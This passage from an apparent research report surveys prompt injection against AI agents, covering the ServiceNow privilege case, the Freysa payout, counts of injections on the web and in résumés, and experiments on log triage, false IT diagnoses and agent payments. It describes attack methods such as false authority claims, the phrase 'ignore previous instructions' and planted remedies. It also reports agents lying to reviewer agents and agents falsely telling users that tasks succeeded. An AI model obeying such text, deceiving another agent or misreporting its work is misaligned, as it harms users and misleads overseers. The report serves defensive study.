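The first agent would have looked harmless in a review, much as Cline's triage job did. The attack succeeded because ServiceNow's agents run by default with the privileges of whoever started the conversation, in this case the administrator. If the agents' privileges had dropped to those of the ticket's author, as the rule David C cites would require, ServiceNow's ordinary access controls would have blocked the request.

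AppOmni describes only its own tests and does not report that a real attacker has used the method. When Costello contacted ServiceNow, the company said the agents were behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the finding was alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI".

Ravia knew of no administrator setting that could have prevented EchoLeak, so Copilot's users depended on Microsoft for a fix. ServiceNow's customers, by contrast, have to protect themselves by changing settings, and they may not know they need to, because the software groups agents into teams and makes them discoverable by default. Costello recommends putting agents with different duties into separate teams and running any tool that changes records or sends email in a supervised mode, where a person reviews each action first. AppOmni sells a monitoring product for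 this problem, but neither change requires it.

### A contest in which the model held the money

The clearest public case of a manipulated model paying out money is a game called Freysa. In November 2024, its organisers gave a language model control of a cryptocurrency prize fund and instructed it never to release the money. Players paid a fee for each message they sent to try to get it to release the money, and the fees added to the fund.

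According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), 195 players made 482 attempts. The winner persuaded the model that the function for approving a payout also handled incoming money, and then offered to donate $100. The model called the function to accept the donation and so paid the fund out to the player. According to The Decoder, the winner had also posed as an administrator. The Block's later article *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* puts the fund at $47,316.05 and the price of the last message at $449.22.

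The payment was real, though hardly a theft, as the organisers had invited people to try. The model seems to have approved it because it mistook the payment for an incoming deposit, not because it had concluded that the player deserved the prize. The software behind the model received only the call to the approval function, without the reason for it.

The organisers' ban on payouts evidently existed only as an instruction to the model, since the payment went through as soon as the model misinterpreted what it was approving. A rule in ordinary code could have blocked the transfer, though blocking every transfer would also have ended the game.

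Freysa's model withstood about 480 attempts before the loss, but that record didn't establish that it was safe. If the attempts had been independent trials of equal strength, they would have supported a failure rate below roughly 0.6%, with 95% confidence. A 0.6% rate would still allow six losses in 1,000 attempts, the number of requests the refund desk receives in a day. The attempts also weren't equal, because players could change their approach after each failure. Freysa's players had to pay for every try, whereas a customer can usually submit a complaint form for free.

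### The false tweet of April 2013

Software acted on text from outsiders long before language models. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press news agency and posted a false report that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Press Herald reported that the Dow Jones index of US shares fell 143 points, or 1%, in two minutes. The agency quickly announced that the report was false, and prices recovered. Miedema's *Speed traders eyed after Twitter hack attack* puts the temporary loss across the S&P 500, a broader index, at $136.5 billion.

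Some trading programs at the time analyzed news by counting positive and negative words or looking for particular word combinations. The tweet's effect on such a program would resemble judgment manipulation, although Qu and colleagues' definition excludes plain lies like this one.

The timing leaves little doubt that the tweet caused the fall, but it is much less certain that a program that had read the tweet *started* the selling.

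*Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading* (Rogow, 2013) states as fact that a program searching for keywords set off the sale, but also reports that regulators had not identified the firm or firms responsible. It cites programmers and traders who thought almost anyone could have built such a program, perhaps a small firm whose selling then led larger firms to sell. Their opinion makes the explanation plausible but does not show that it happened.

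Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, thought that humans had traded first. *Tweet Retreat* (Gandel, 2013) reports that Hunsader found high-speed trading firms did not react until 15 seconds after the tweet, although most of their programs respond within milliseconds. Most of the programs also reacted only to specific scheduled news, such as the monthly jobs figures. On this account, programs that follow prices joined in once people had begun to sell, and some may have been quicker to leave the market because they had already detected the bad news. A fifth of the market's trading volume disappeared in 20 seconds.

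The 15-second gap is good evidence against the fastest programs but weaker evidence against a slow one at a small firm, which Rogow's sources suspected. The Press Herald gave both explanations that week and called the sequence of trades "a bit of a mystery". *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, a later academic article, argues that the speed of events and the secrecy of the algorithms make it hard to say what caused what.

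US derivatives regulators discussed the episode a week later. O’Malia (2013), in *Opening Statement*, added a session on it to a committee meeting so that exchanges and technology experts could compare views. Chilton (2013), in *Meltdown Moments*, thought high-frequency traders had probably profited from both the fall and the recovery. According to Miedema, people in the market blamed automated trading, and the agency's chairman saw the episode as a reason to keep working towards regulating it. These statements do not establish that automated reading of the news started the fall, though automated trading probably deepened it.

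### Payments by agents in 2026

People have since begun to let AI agents make payments, and attackers have tried to exploit this. In July 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. As with Unit 42's examples, this does not show that any agent obeyed the text. In November, *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (PYMNTS, 2026) described a test at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten leading models bypassed users' policies to lift spending caps.

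*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published by the British think tank RUSI on 2 December 2026, argues that regulation has not caught up with fraud that deceives the customer's AI agent, rather than the customer, into making a payment.

### How the design shaped the damage

The cases roughly match the three designs from the refund desk. The advertisement reviewer's placement is an assumption, because nobody has identified the system the page was meant for.

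| Case | Design | What a wrong verdict could reach | What is known to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam advertisement | Fixed outcomes | The people who would see the advertisement | An attempt with an unknown result |
| Freysa | Fixed outcomes | The whole prize fund | A payout, in an open contest |
| 2013 tweet | Fixed outcomes, if programs read it | A firm's trading account, then the wider market | A brief fall with a disputed trigger |
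| EchoLeak | Filled-in details | Whatever was in Copilot's input | A demonstration |
| Bunq | Filled-in details | A customer's trust in the bank's app | A demonstration |
| ServiceNow | Open-ended tools | Whatever the reader's privileges and the team's tools allowed | A demonstration |

Freysa's model could only refuse or pay, so the winner could not have used it to read someone's mail, but a single payment emptied the fund. The refund desk has equally few options, but its $200 ceiling keeps each loss small. Having few options limits the kinds of harm possible, but the amount each option puts at risk has to be limited separately.

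In the EchoLeak and Bunq cases, the software limited the model to a harmless type of action, showing the user an answer. The attackers only needed to influence the answer's content. Restricting what a browser loads would stop answers from leaking data, as one did in EchoLeak. It would protect Bunq's customers less, because a deceptive message can work as plain text.

ServiceNow's agents had the widest range of actions, and Costello's results varied accordingly, from a copied ticket to a new administrator. Costello attributes the possible impact to the tools available to the agents in a team. The amount of supervision also matters. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, a browser assistant, that let another browser extension forge the user's click and make the assistant read the user's mail. The attack did not require a manipulated verdict, but the finders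 rated the flaw high in severity by default and critical if the user had allowed the assistant to act without asking.

In these case reports, the systems with the widest access to private data were attacked only in researchers' demonstrations. Criminals may not have exploited such systems much yet, but attacks could also have gone unnoticed. In a successful EchoLeak attack, the victim would have seen a normal answer that did not cite the hostile email. Freysa's loss, by contrast, was public from the start because the organisers ran it as a contest.

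According to Rogow, some traders avoided the 2013 fall altogether. Their programs checked the tweet against other verified sources, movements in the wider market, and the location and clustering of other tweets. When nothing confirmed the report, the programs automatically stopped trading. They could do this without detecting that the Associated Press account had been hacked, because they relied on evidence the hackers did not control.

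## How often hostile text reaches deployed systems

Estimating how often hostile text leads to damage requires three rates: how often the material a model reads contains hostile text, how often the model obeys that text, and how often a damaging action follows when it does. In 2026, several teams counted hostile text and some also tested whether models obeyed it, but none measured the actions that followed.

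Reports often fail to distinguish between hostile text that exists, text that an agent has read, and text that an agent has acted on. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, an April 2026 report from the security company Forcepoint, Sewani describes ten live web pages and concludes that in every case an agent reads the page and "a real-world action executes". Sewani gives no evidence that any agent acted on the pages.

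### Counts on the public web

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) made the most careful count, in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They collected known injection phrases from papers and incident reports and varied the wording to make 3,963 phrases. They then searched for these phrases in about half of the October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion pages on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). Many of the 27,860 matches were tutorials or news about prompt injection. Two reviewers sorted the matches, leaving 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

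That is about 8 pages in every million. The number of hosts is a better guide to how many people do this, because one line in a site's template can appear on hundreds of pages. For example, the 1,463 pages that contained a request for the model to write a story on some topic were all on two hosts.

To see a wider variety of injections, the researchers added 3,312 from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. They found these by searching for injection phrases, so the additions can't be used to estimate prevalence. The table covers the combined set, and one injection can have several aims.

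| Aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose a visitor as an AI bot | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Improve someone's reputation or ranking | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 |

"Disrupt" mostly means asking for random numbers or other nonsense. Only 157 injections contained commands such as deleting a database, 502 demanded a positive review, and 48 promoted a job candidate. In the Common Crawl part of the data, site operators had written about four fifths of the injections. Most of this looks like website owners trying to disrupt scrapers, and little of it was aimed at judgments used to release money or grant access.

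Google published its own analysis of Common Crawl in April, using monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages. Its researchers searched for typical phrases, used a Gemini model to judge whether each one was out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, advice to models on how to summarise a page, search-engine promotion and attempts to keep agents away, including a page that lured them to an endless stream of text. The few attempts at theft were crude, and the researchers saw little use of the more advanced methods public since 2025.

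Google's only figure is a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. Khodayari and colleagues cite this rise as a sign that the activity may have spread since their snapshot. But Google gives no prevalence rate or starting number, so the rise could be, for example, from 25 pages to 33.

Forcepoint's report, published the same week, is a list of cases, so it can't supply a rate either. One web page in the report has instructions for payment agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. The sum and service match one of Unit 42's examples, so the two companies may have found the same page. Another page has text telling models that the copyright owner forbids them to answer and suggesting a poem about corn instead. Sewani classes this as denial of service, but Khodayari and colleagues would probably have counted it as content protection.

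Sewani also reads the shared wording on several sites as a sign of "organized tooling". Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of injections, but say their data do not show coordination. People copying a well-known joke would produce much the same pattern. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the Google and Forcepoint reports and notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

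A count from the autumn does not suggest a surge. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) examined 217 million responses from Common Crawl's September 2026 crawl, looking only at headers, the technical fields that a server sends with a page and browsers don't display. Andrews found 7,959 sites that sent a header meant for AI systems, nearly always to point them to a guide or a tool. Thirty sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks. Andrews's company, Signals Corps, also checked the files in which 113,457 sites address AI agents, and found injection attempts in two. Khodayari and colleagues had searched both page text and headers, and found 5,408 of their Common Crawl injections in headers. Andrews's header count is narrower than theirs and used a smaller sample and a different search method, so it can't show whether the total has grown.

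### A count where applicants have something to gain

Strangers' text also reaches models through forms, mail and uploads, which no public archive contains. The best measurement from such a channel is in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment platform hireEZ, some dating back to 2019. A detector looked for text that a person could not see, such as tiny or background-coloured type, and a model then judged whether someone had hidden it on purpose. This process flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%.

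More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained hidden lists of skills, requirements copied from the job advertisement, or invented experience, with no instructions to the model. Most of this is judgment manipulation as this report defines it, and some is ordinary lying. Explicit instructions appeared in roughly 140 résumés, or about 700 per million, which is still nearly ninety times the rate for web pages. The difference is unsurprising, since applicants can guess that software will read their résumés, and they stand to gain if it is misled.

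Much of this predates language models. In the dataset with the longer history, the rate was already between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, when applicants were presumably trying to fool keyword searches. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity caused the rise and fear of detection caused the fall, but they did not test either explanation.

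They call their 1% a conservative lower bound, which seems slightly too confident. In their manual checks, about 14% of the detector's flags were false alarms, and these outnumbered the extra cases that a second detector found. They also inspected 100 résumés that both detectors had cleared and found no hidden text, but that result is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%. The true figure could therefore be a little below 1% or several times higher. The study did not measure whether any of the hidden text changed a screening result.

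### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues also tested how models respond to injections that people actually publish. They sampled 100 distinct injections, each with a page that contained it, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four formats, for 5,200 runs in all. The researchers read each answer and found that the model had followed the injected instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%.

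Models obeyed the hostile text in 3.9% of runs when they received the page as plain text, 1.1% when they received its HTML code, and 0.2% when they received the full server response. The code shows that a passage is invisible or sits in a comment, while in plain text it looks like any other sentence. Smaller models given plain text had the highest rate, at 8%, or about 24 of 300 runs. Closed commercial models obeyed in 0.6% of runs across all formats.

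Some of the low figures reflect failed runs more than resistance to the injection. The longer formats exceeded some models' input limits, and about a quarter of the runs on full server responses ended in an error. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but followed it anyway.

These rates are for crude text that nobody had adapted to a particular target. Attacks succeed more often in staged tests. Andrews notes that in Anthropic's 2025 trials of its browser assistant, 11.2% of attacks succeeded despite the product's defences. The rate also depends on the operator's instructions. When Andrews planted test headers for current Claude models, the models detected them and by default did nothing. When the user's prompt included an instruction to follow the site's directions, the models did so in 7 of 9 runs. Nine runs is a small sample, but an operator could easily write such a prompt without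 thinking of it as a security decision.

### From an obeyed instruction to an action

Khodayari and colleagues say they did not measure whether an altered summary would affect an agent's later actions. How often that happens depends on what the system can do.

Suppose a system reads 10 million web pages a day as plain text. At 8 pages per million, 80 of them contain an injection, and a model that obeys 4% of the time follows about three. Most of these ask for nonsense. Suppose 1% ask for something damaging that the system can do, which is roughly the share of injections in the study that contained destructive commands. The chance of damage is then about 1 in 300 million per page. A test on a million random pages would almost certainly show no damage, but in daily use the system would do something damaging about once a month.

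The refund desk reads only 1,000 requests a day, a ten-thousandth of the crawler's volume, but its claimants can gain money by manipulating the model. If 1% of them add manipulative text, as in the résumés, and the model approves 5% of those bad claims as a result, the shop makes a wrongful payment every other day, because the software pays whatever the model approves. If all of those claims concern real orders of $200 or less, the shop loses up to $36,500 a year. The 5% is invented, but the comparison doesn't depend much on it. A system's exposure depends more on who writes the material it reads and what actions its verdicts trigger than on how much it reads.

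Multiplying average rates is also accurate only if the rates are unrelated, which is roughly true of pranks. Someone who wants money will choose a system that can make payments, write text for it, and try again after each refusal, so all three rates rise together and multiplying their averages understates the risk. Laboratory results can overstate the risk, because the unsafe action rate is measured only when an attack is present. A 10% rate from such a test means little for a deployment without an estimate of how often attacks arrive.

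### Criminal interest

Criminals have begun to sell programs that insert hidden instructions into emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, according to *Notes from Underground*, a July 2026 report by the email security company Proofpoint. They sell them on closed forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The calendar version doesn't require the recipient to click anything, because many mail systems add invitations automatically and an assistant may then summarise them.

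Proofpoint calls the tools experimental and doubts that an agent would process the text that one of them places in a PDF. It speculates that most criminals have had little reason to switch from deceiving people, which still works well. In August, Cybersecurity Dive reported that Proofpoint had not yet found specific attacks that used the tools. An advertisement is weaker evidence than a known victim because it shows only that a seller expects buyers, but $150 is little to spend for anyone who finds a system they can profit from.

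### What the counts miss

Common Crawl skips pages behind a login, so it misses most social media and all private mail, support tickets and claim forms. Most of the automated verdicts described so far rely on text from such channels. The résumé study covers one of them, using data from one company. Comparable counts for mail or refund claims would need similar access to private records.

A search for known phrases also finds only text that resembles known attacks. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found try to replace the model's task, but they had searched for phrases like "ignore previous instructions", so the figure partly reflects the search. Misleading text without an instruction would not have matched. Zhang and colleagues ran three general-purpose injection detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. Two caught 7 and 5 of the 100.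 The third caught 87, but fewer than 1% of its alarms were correct. Even the researchers' own method depends on the text being hidden, so it would miss an exaggeration in plain view.

An attack on a single system may never appear in an archive like Common Crawl, because a website can show hostile text only to the targeted agent and serve a harmless page to everyone else. Some servers already distinguish AI bots from other visitors. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had correctly identified the crawler as one.

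The refund shop could look for unnoticed attacks by having a clerk recheck a random sample of paid claims. In the example above, about 1 request in 2,000 leads to a wrongful payment. A clerk who rechecked 20 requests a day would need about 300 days to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

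## Experiments on moving a model's verdict

Zhang and colleagues found hidden text in about 1% of résumés but could not tell whether it had changed anyone's score, because nobody had scored the same résumés without it. Experiments make that comparison. Researchers have a model judge cases whose right answers they know, then have it judge the same cases again with planted content added and nothing else changed. The difference between the two sets of verdicts is the planted content's effect.

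Suppose the refund shop gives its model 100 bogus claims and the model approves 12. When a sentence is planted in each claim, it approves 30, an increase of 18 percentage points. A tester who ran only the altered claims would report 30% and wrongly attribute all 30 approvals to the attack. The test also needs honest claims, because a model that rejected every claim would seem immune to the attack, and repeated runs, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Published experiments often lack one of these parts, usually the unaltered cases.

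### Planted text in security logs

Computer systems keep logs, which are records of events such as logins and page requests. Security teams have begun to use language models to sort these logs. Intruders write part of the logs themselves, because logs store details such as the usernames they try and the web addresses they request.

In May 2026, Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested what happens when those fields also contain text meant for the model. They generated 200 log entries for each test, of which 120 recorded attacks and 80 were harmless, and added text to one field of every malicious entry. The model was gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It had to label each entry, summarise it, or recommend a response. Four kinds of planted text, four levels of protection and three tasks made 48 conditions. With no protection, the planted text succeeded this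 often:

| Planted text | Attack labelled benign | Misleading summary | "No action" recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt command to ignore instructions | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| False claim of authority | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| Imitation of the system's own formatting | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Command made to look like encoded data | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A note that seemed to come from a colleague with authority changed two thirds of the labels, while the best-known form of prompt injection had almost no effect.

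Performance was worst on summaries. In the 96% condition, the summaries left the attack out, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. None explicitly called the entry benign, so software that checked only for that word would have missed them all. The scoring may explain part of the gap between tasks, because a label counted as a failure only if it was plainly wrong, whereas a summary could fail by omission.

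Pandey and Bhujang report no condition without planted text, so the table shows failure rates rather than changes caused by the planted text. The missing baseline matters less because the disguised commands failed every time, which suggests the model rarely missed these attacks on its own. But an odd-looking command could also have made an entry seem more suspicious than it would have been untouched.

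Some protections helped more than others. When the prompt marked each field as untrusted data, false authority changed only 15% of labels. The figure was 22% with a keyword filter added, and 33% with a fixed list of answers but no filter. The margin of error is 7 to 9 points, so the difference between 15% and 22% could be chance, but the 33% is harder to dismiss. Pandey and Bhujang point out that restricting the answer doesn't stop the model from reading the false claim first. The refund desk's two-word list of answers has the same weakness.

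Averaged over all tasks and texts, the attack success rate fell from 26.6% with no protection to 11.8% with the restricted answers. That average includes two kinds of text that hardly ever worked. An attacker who used the most effective kind for each task would still have changed 33% of labels, 38% of summaries and 20% of recommendations.

The study also included a simulated analyst, a program that imitated a model's responses using rates from earlier research. In the simulation, blunt commands succeeded 92% of the time on unprotected labels, but they never succeeded on the real model. Anyone who estimates today's risk from older published rates could be wrong by a similar margin.

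### False diagnoses for IT-operations agents

Some companies let agents investigate faults in their computer systems. An alert starts the agent, which reads *telemetry* (logs, performance figures and records of how requests moved through the system), decides what went wrong, and recommends or applies a fix. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) tested whether an outsider with no account could choose the fix.

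The researchers triggered errors through the public side of a test application to get text of their choosing into its telemetry. The text gave a believable but false explanation of the errors. As a remedy, it proposed installing software from an untrusted source, returning to an older version with known flaws, or weakening a security setting, any of which would leave the system less secure. It did not order the agent to do anything unrelated to its job.

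The researchers tested every combination of three applications, two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three remedies five times each, for 180 runs. On average, the agent settled on the attacker's remedy about 90% of the time. Another model judged whether the agent's remedy matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgments they checked by hand.

For comparison, the researchers put the same kind of harmful remedy into ten ordinary injection texts and tested each three times against the easiest target. None worked. In more than half of those runs the agent identified the telemetry as malicious, and in some it proposed countermeasures. The false diagnosis succeeded because it looked like an answer to the problem the agent was already diagnosing. It also got past three commercial or academic prompt-injection detectors.

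The agents made the false diagnosis more convincing by adding true details. In one run, the attacker had not supplied the web server's version, but the agent looked up the exact version and cited it as part of the cause. An engineer reading the agent's report would have seen a specific, correct fact about the company's own system.

Attacks succeeded least often, at 82%, in a hotel-booking application whose telemetry recorded only the web addresses of requests, because the encoding of those addresses garbled the planted text. Because telemetry has a predictable structure, Pasquini and colleagues could build a defence that finds the fields outsiders can write to and replaces their contents before the agent reads them. This blocked the attacks without making the agents noticeably worse at diagnosing faults, which seldom depends on text from outsiders. The refund desk could not use this defence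 because the text outsiders write is the evidence it has to assess.

The study assumed that the systems' owners had not anticipated the attack, and the 90% figure applies to that case. It is not an estimate for companies' live systems, where permissions and checks vary. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) reviewed the wider field in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* and found fairly strong evidence about agents that read and diagnose, but much less about agents that change configurations.

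### One agent misleads another

In the log and telemetry studies, the attacker wrote a text and did not follow up, whereas a second model can respond to objections. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (November 2026), Smith, Guo and colleagues had one agent seek approval from another, which checked the request against a written policy. The requests concerned a plan for using personal data, a piece of code with a security flaw, and a draft research report that departed from its registered method. Each contained a reason to refuse. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 mini each served as the reviewer, and the agents could exchange up to eight messages.

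When the researchers told the requesting agent to deceive, approvals rose by 31 percentage points over runs without such an instruction. Telling it to persuade honestly raised approvals by 19 points, and telling it to use threats raised them by 6. However, the requesting agents didn't keep to their assigned methods, and 57% of the conversations in which they were told to persuade honestly contained a false claim.

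When the requesting agent had orders to deceive, the reviewer approved 43% of requests that came with a false claim and 27% of those without one. This comparison is weaker evidence than the 31-point rise, because the researchers assigned the orders but not the lies. An agent might lie more when the reviewer seems receptive. The gap was much larger in the data-protection cases (48% against 16%) than in code review (48% against 44%). In code review, many approvals without a recorded lie rested on statements about how the software would run, which the agent could not have known. The reviewer repeated these statements as fact, but the scoring did not count them as false because the documents neither confirmed nor contradicted them.

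The 31-point figure may be somewhat too high because an agent told to influence the reviewer could keep arguing after a refusal, while the comparison runs ended at the reviewer's first decision. But agents that made threats had the same extra chances and gained far less, so persistence alone probably doesn't explain most of the effect.

Reviewers handled open pressure well. When they refused after a threat, they named the threat 80% of the time and usually added that it was irrelevant to the case. They were much worse at doubting claims they could not check. Like the requesting agent, a stranger who writes to the refund desk can make such claims, because only the stranger has seen the kettle.

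### A public competition

Researchers who write their own planted text may be bad at it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead reports a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from nine companies, in 41 scenarios where an agent used business tools, wrote code or operated a screen. In one scenario, the agent sorted a user's email, and the attacker wanted it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary.

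An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action. In most scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to give the user no sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents with business tools were the most vulnerable overall, with 4.8% of attempts succeeding.

These percentages depend on how many poor attempts people made, so they don't reliably show what a skilled attacker could do. The number of scenarios in which anyone succeeded is a better measure. Of the 37 scenarios in the main results, participants succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For most models, successes grew at a fairly steady rate as participants made more attempts.

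Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Outsiders usually know less, so the term is reasonable for everyday conditions. But the rates aren't a strict upper bound, because they average over beginners and experts.

The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. One template, stating that the model was inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker therefore doesn't have to start from scratch for each product. Many attacks also failed when the researchers repeated them on the original model, so one refusal or success is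 weak evidence of how the next attempt will go.

### An ordinary request from the wrong person

AgentDojo, a widely used test published in 2024, gives agents everyday tasks, such as paying bills, and plants instructions in the material they read. Its standard attack is a message that claims to come from the user and asks for something unrelated to the task. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, September 2026) compared that attack with two other texts on ten AgentDojo tasks. One was a less conspicuous injected instruction, and the other was an ordinary request from somebody involved in the task, such as the person due a refund, to change a detail that only the user should decide. Each model ran each task four times with each text, so the figures are out of 40.

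| Model | AgentDojo's attack | Injected instruction | Request from someone without authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 7 | 24 |

Ten tasks are a small sample, but the main part of the study found the same pattern when it tested 16 models on 618 tasks in simulated phone and web applications. Each task had an untouched version, which makes this the cleanest comparison of the five studies. On average, an injected instruction made a model fail 10% of the tasks it had otherwise passed, and a request from someone without authority made it fail 42%. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 97% of the untouched tasks, 94% with an injected instruction, and 46% with the unauthorised request. Agents acted on such requests about as often when money or passwords were involved as when the change was easy to reverse, and often told the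 user that the task had succeeded.

Some of these failures are debatable. In most of the main study's scenarios, the user told the agent to read recent messages before starting, which the agent could take as a hint that they mattered. A human assistant might also honour a friend's request about where to send the friend's own refund. The standing instructions limited the agent to what the user asked, but they also forbade it to ask for confirmation. A sensible assistant would ask, so a product that lets its agent do so might do much better.

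The effect also varied with where the text was placed. An injected instruction reduced the number of passed tasks by 4% when it was in an email and by 24% when it was in a text message. The wording also differed between those cases, so the medium may not be the cause, but a gap that large shows how much a result can depend on the test designer's choices.

### Do newer models resist injection?

Many models resist standard attacks. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested AgentDojo's attack on two undefended 2026 models and recorded no successes in 20 trials on each. That result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%, and a model can score zero without ignoring the injected text. The same models attempted seven actions that the attacker wanted, which an external check blocked.

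AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if the agent completes the exact action the attacker wanted, so an agent that delays or makes mistakes can look resistant. *Render Before Reading* (2026) recorded no successful attacks against Claude Haiku 4.5 under AgentDojo's default instructions, but the agent had often put off payments because it lacked details. The researchers therefore told it to act without asking for clarification.

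Attacks succeeded more often in tests that used other models or other attack methods. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), the standard attack succeeded 7.7% of the time against the open model Gemma 4 and 26% against gpt-oss, even though both had instructions to ignore orders in the material they read. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) used AgentDojo's tasks with different attacks, which succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-5.5 and a Claude Haiku model when nothing outside the model enforced a refusal. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that merely renaming tools shifted the measured attack rate on two other benchmarks, but barely changed it on AgentDojo.

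Some of this resistance was already present in two models from 2024. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, blunt commands did not change how a small model labelled logs, and in the telemetry study, every ordinary injection failed against GPT-4o. Other methods easily misled both models. A current model's perfect score against blunt commands is therefore weak evidence of recent progress.

Some newer models resist harder attacks better than older ones. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the competition's successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4.1 adopted the false diagnosis in 84% of telemetry runs, compared with 96% for GPT-4o. Across the competition's 13 models, however, general ability was only weakly related to resistance, and that relation could easily be due to chance. A company's training methods seemed to matter more.

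There is little evidence that models are getting better at resisting requests from people without authority. Lia and Dipta found that these requests affected the strongest models most, but their figures suggest this is because those models were more likely to read them. The strongest models read the message in about 95% of runs, while weaker models often never opened it. In the tests that combined all the study's hazards, the eight weaker models acted on the request in 49% of the runs in which they read it, and the eight stronger ones in 43%. GPT-6 Astra did best, at 20%. Claude Fable 5.1 acted in 37%, although it followed an injected instruction in only 0.3% of its runs in those tests.

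It is therefore fair to say that some newer models resist prompt injection when the planted text openly tries to take over their task, but this is a poor basis for trusting their verdicts when the text is relevant, plausible and false. These experiments can't show whether training could ever close that gap.

### How far the designs can be trusted

The five main studies have different weaknesses, which makes their agreement on this point more convincing than any one of them.

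| Study | Models tested | Who adapts | Untouched cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey and Bhujang | One small model from 2024 | Nobody | None reported |
| Pasquini and colleagues | Two, from 2024 and 2025 | The attacker tailors text to each application | None reported, but ordinary injections for comparison |
| Smith and colleagues | Three reviewers from 2026 | The attacker answers objections | Yes, but with fewer chances to approve |
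| Dziemian and colleagues | 13, mostly from 2025 | The attackers see results and retry | None reported |
| Lia and Dipta | 16, mostly from 2026 | Nobody | Yes, for every task |

When the attacker wants an unusual result, an experiment loses little by omitting a test without the attack. An agent would hardly choose a particular untrusted software source or hide a particular email by accident. The omission matters more for ordinary verdicts such as "benign" or "approved", which a model also gets wrong without an attack.

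The log study's main limitation is the age of its model. A cheap model is a natural choice for reading millions of log entries, so the result may describe systems in use, but 68% is not a reliable failure rate for current models in general. Lia and Dipta's results are the best guide to recent models.

Researchers built the cases used in all five studies. Real logs contain cut-off lines and odd formatting, which could spoil a planted text, as happened in the hotel application. Built cases also tend to have a clear right answer. The malicious log entries carried obvious signs of an attack, and Smith and colleagues chose requests that a reviewer would normally refuse. Verdicts on borderline cases might be easier to change, and many of the refund desk's claims would be borderline. Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test, and Smith and colleagues did not control for this.

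Tests with fixed text can understate the danger when the attacker can see the model's verdict. An intruder who plants text in a log usually doesn't learn how the model labelled it, so fixed text is fairly realistic in that case. A refund claimant learns the verdict from whether the money arrives, and can reword the next claim. The competition is therefore a closer match for the refund desk, although its participants were playing for a share of $40,000, while a claimant can collect up to $200 for every success.

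Defenders also adapt, but most of these experiments kept defences fixed. The telemetry attack succeeded about 90% of the time against test applications with no defence designed for it, but the researchers' own filter then stopped it. They did not report how well an attacker who knew about the filter would do over many attempts.

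## How far a wrong verdict travels

A manipulated verdict does damage only if something acts on it. Pandey and Bhujang counted how many labels on security logs changed, but no software in their tests acted on those labels. In September 2026, Safin and colleagues measured the verdict and the action separately in one system, so they could see how many bad verdicts led to bad actions.

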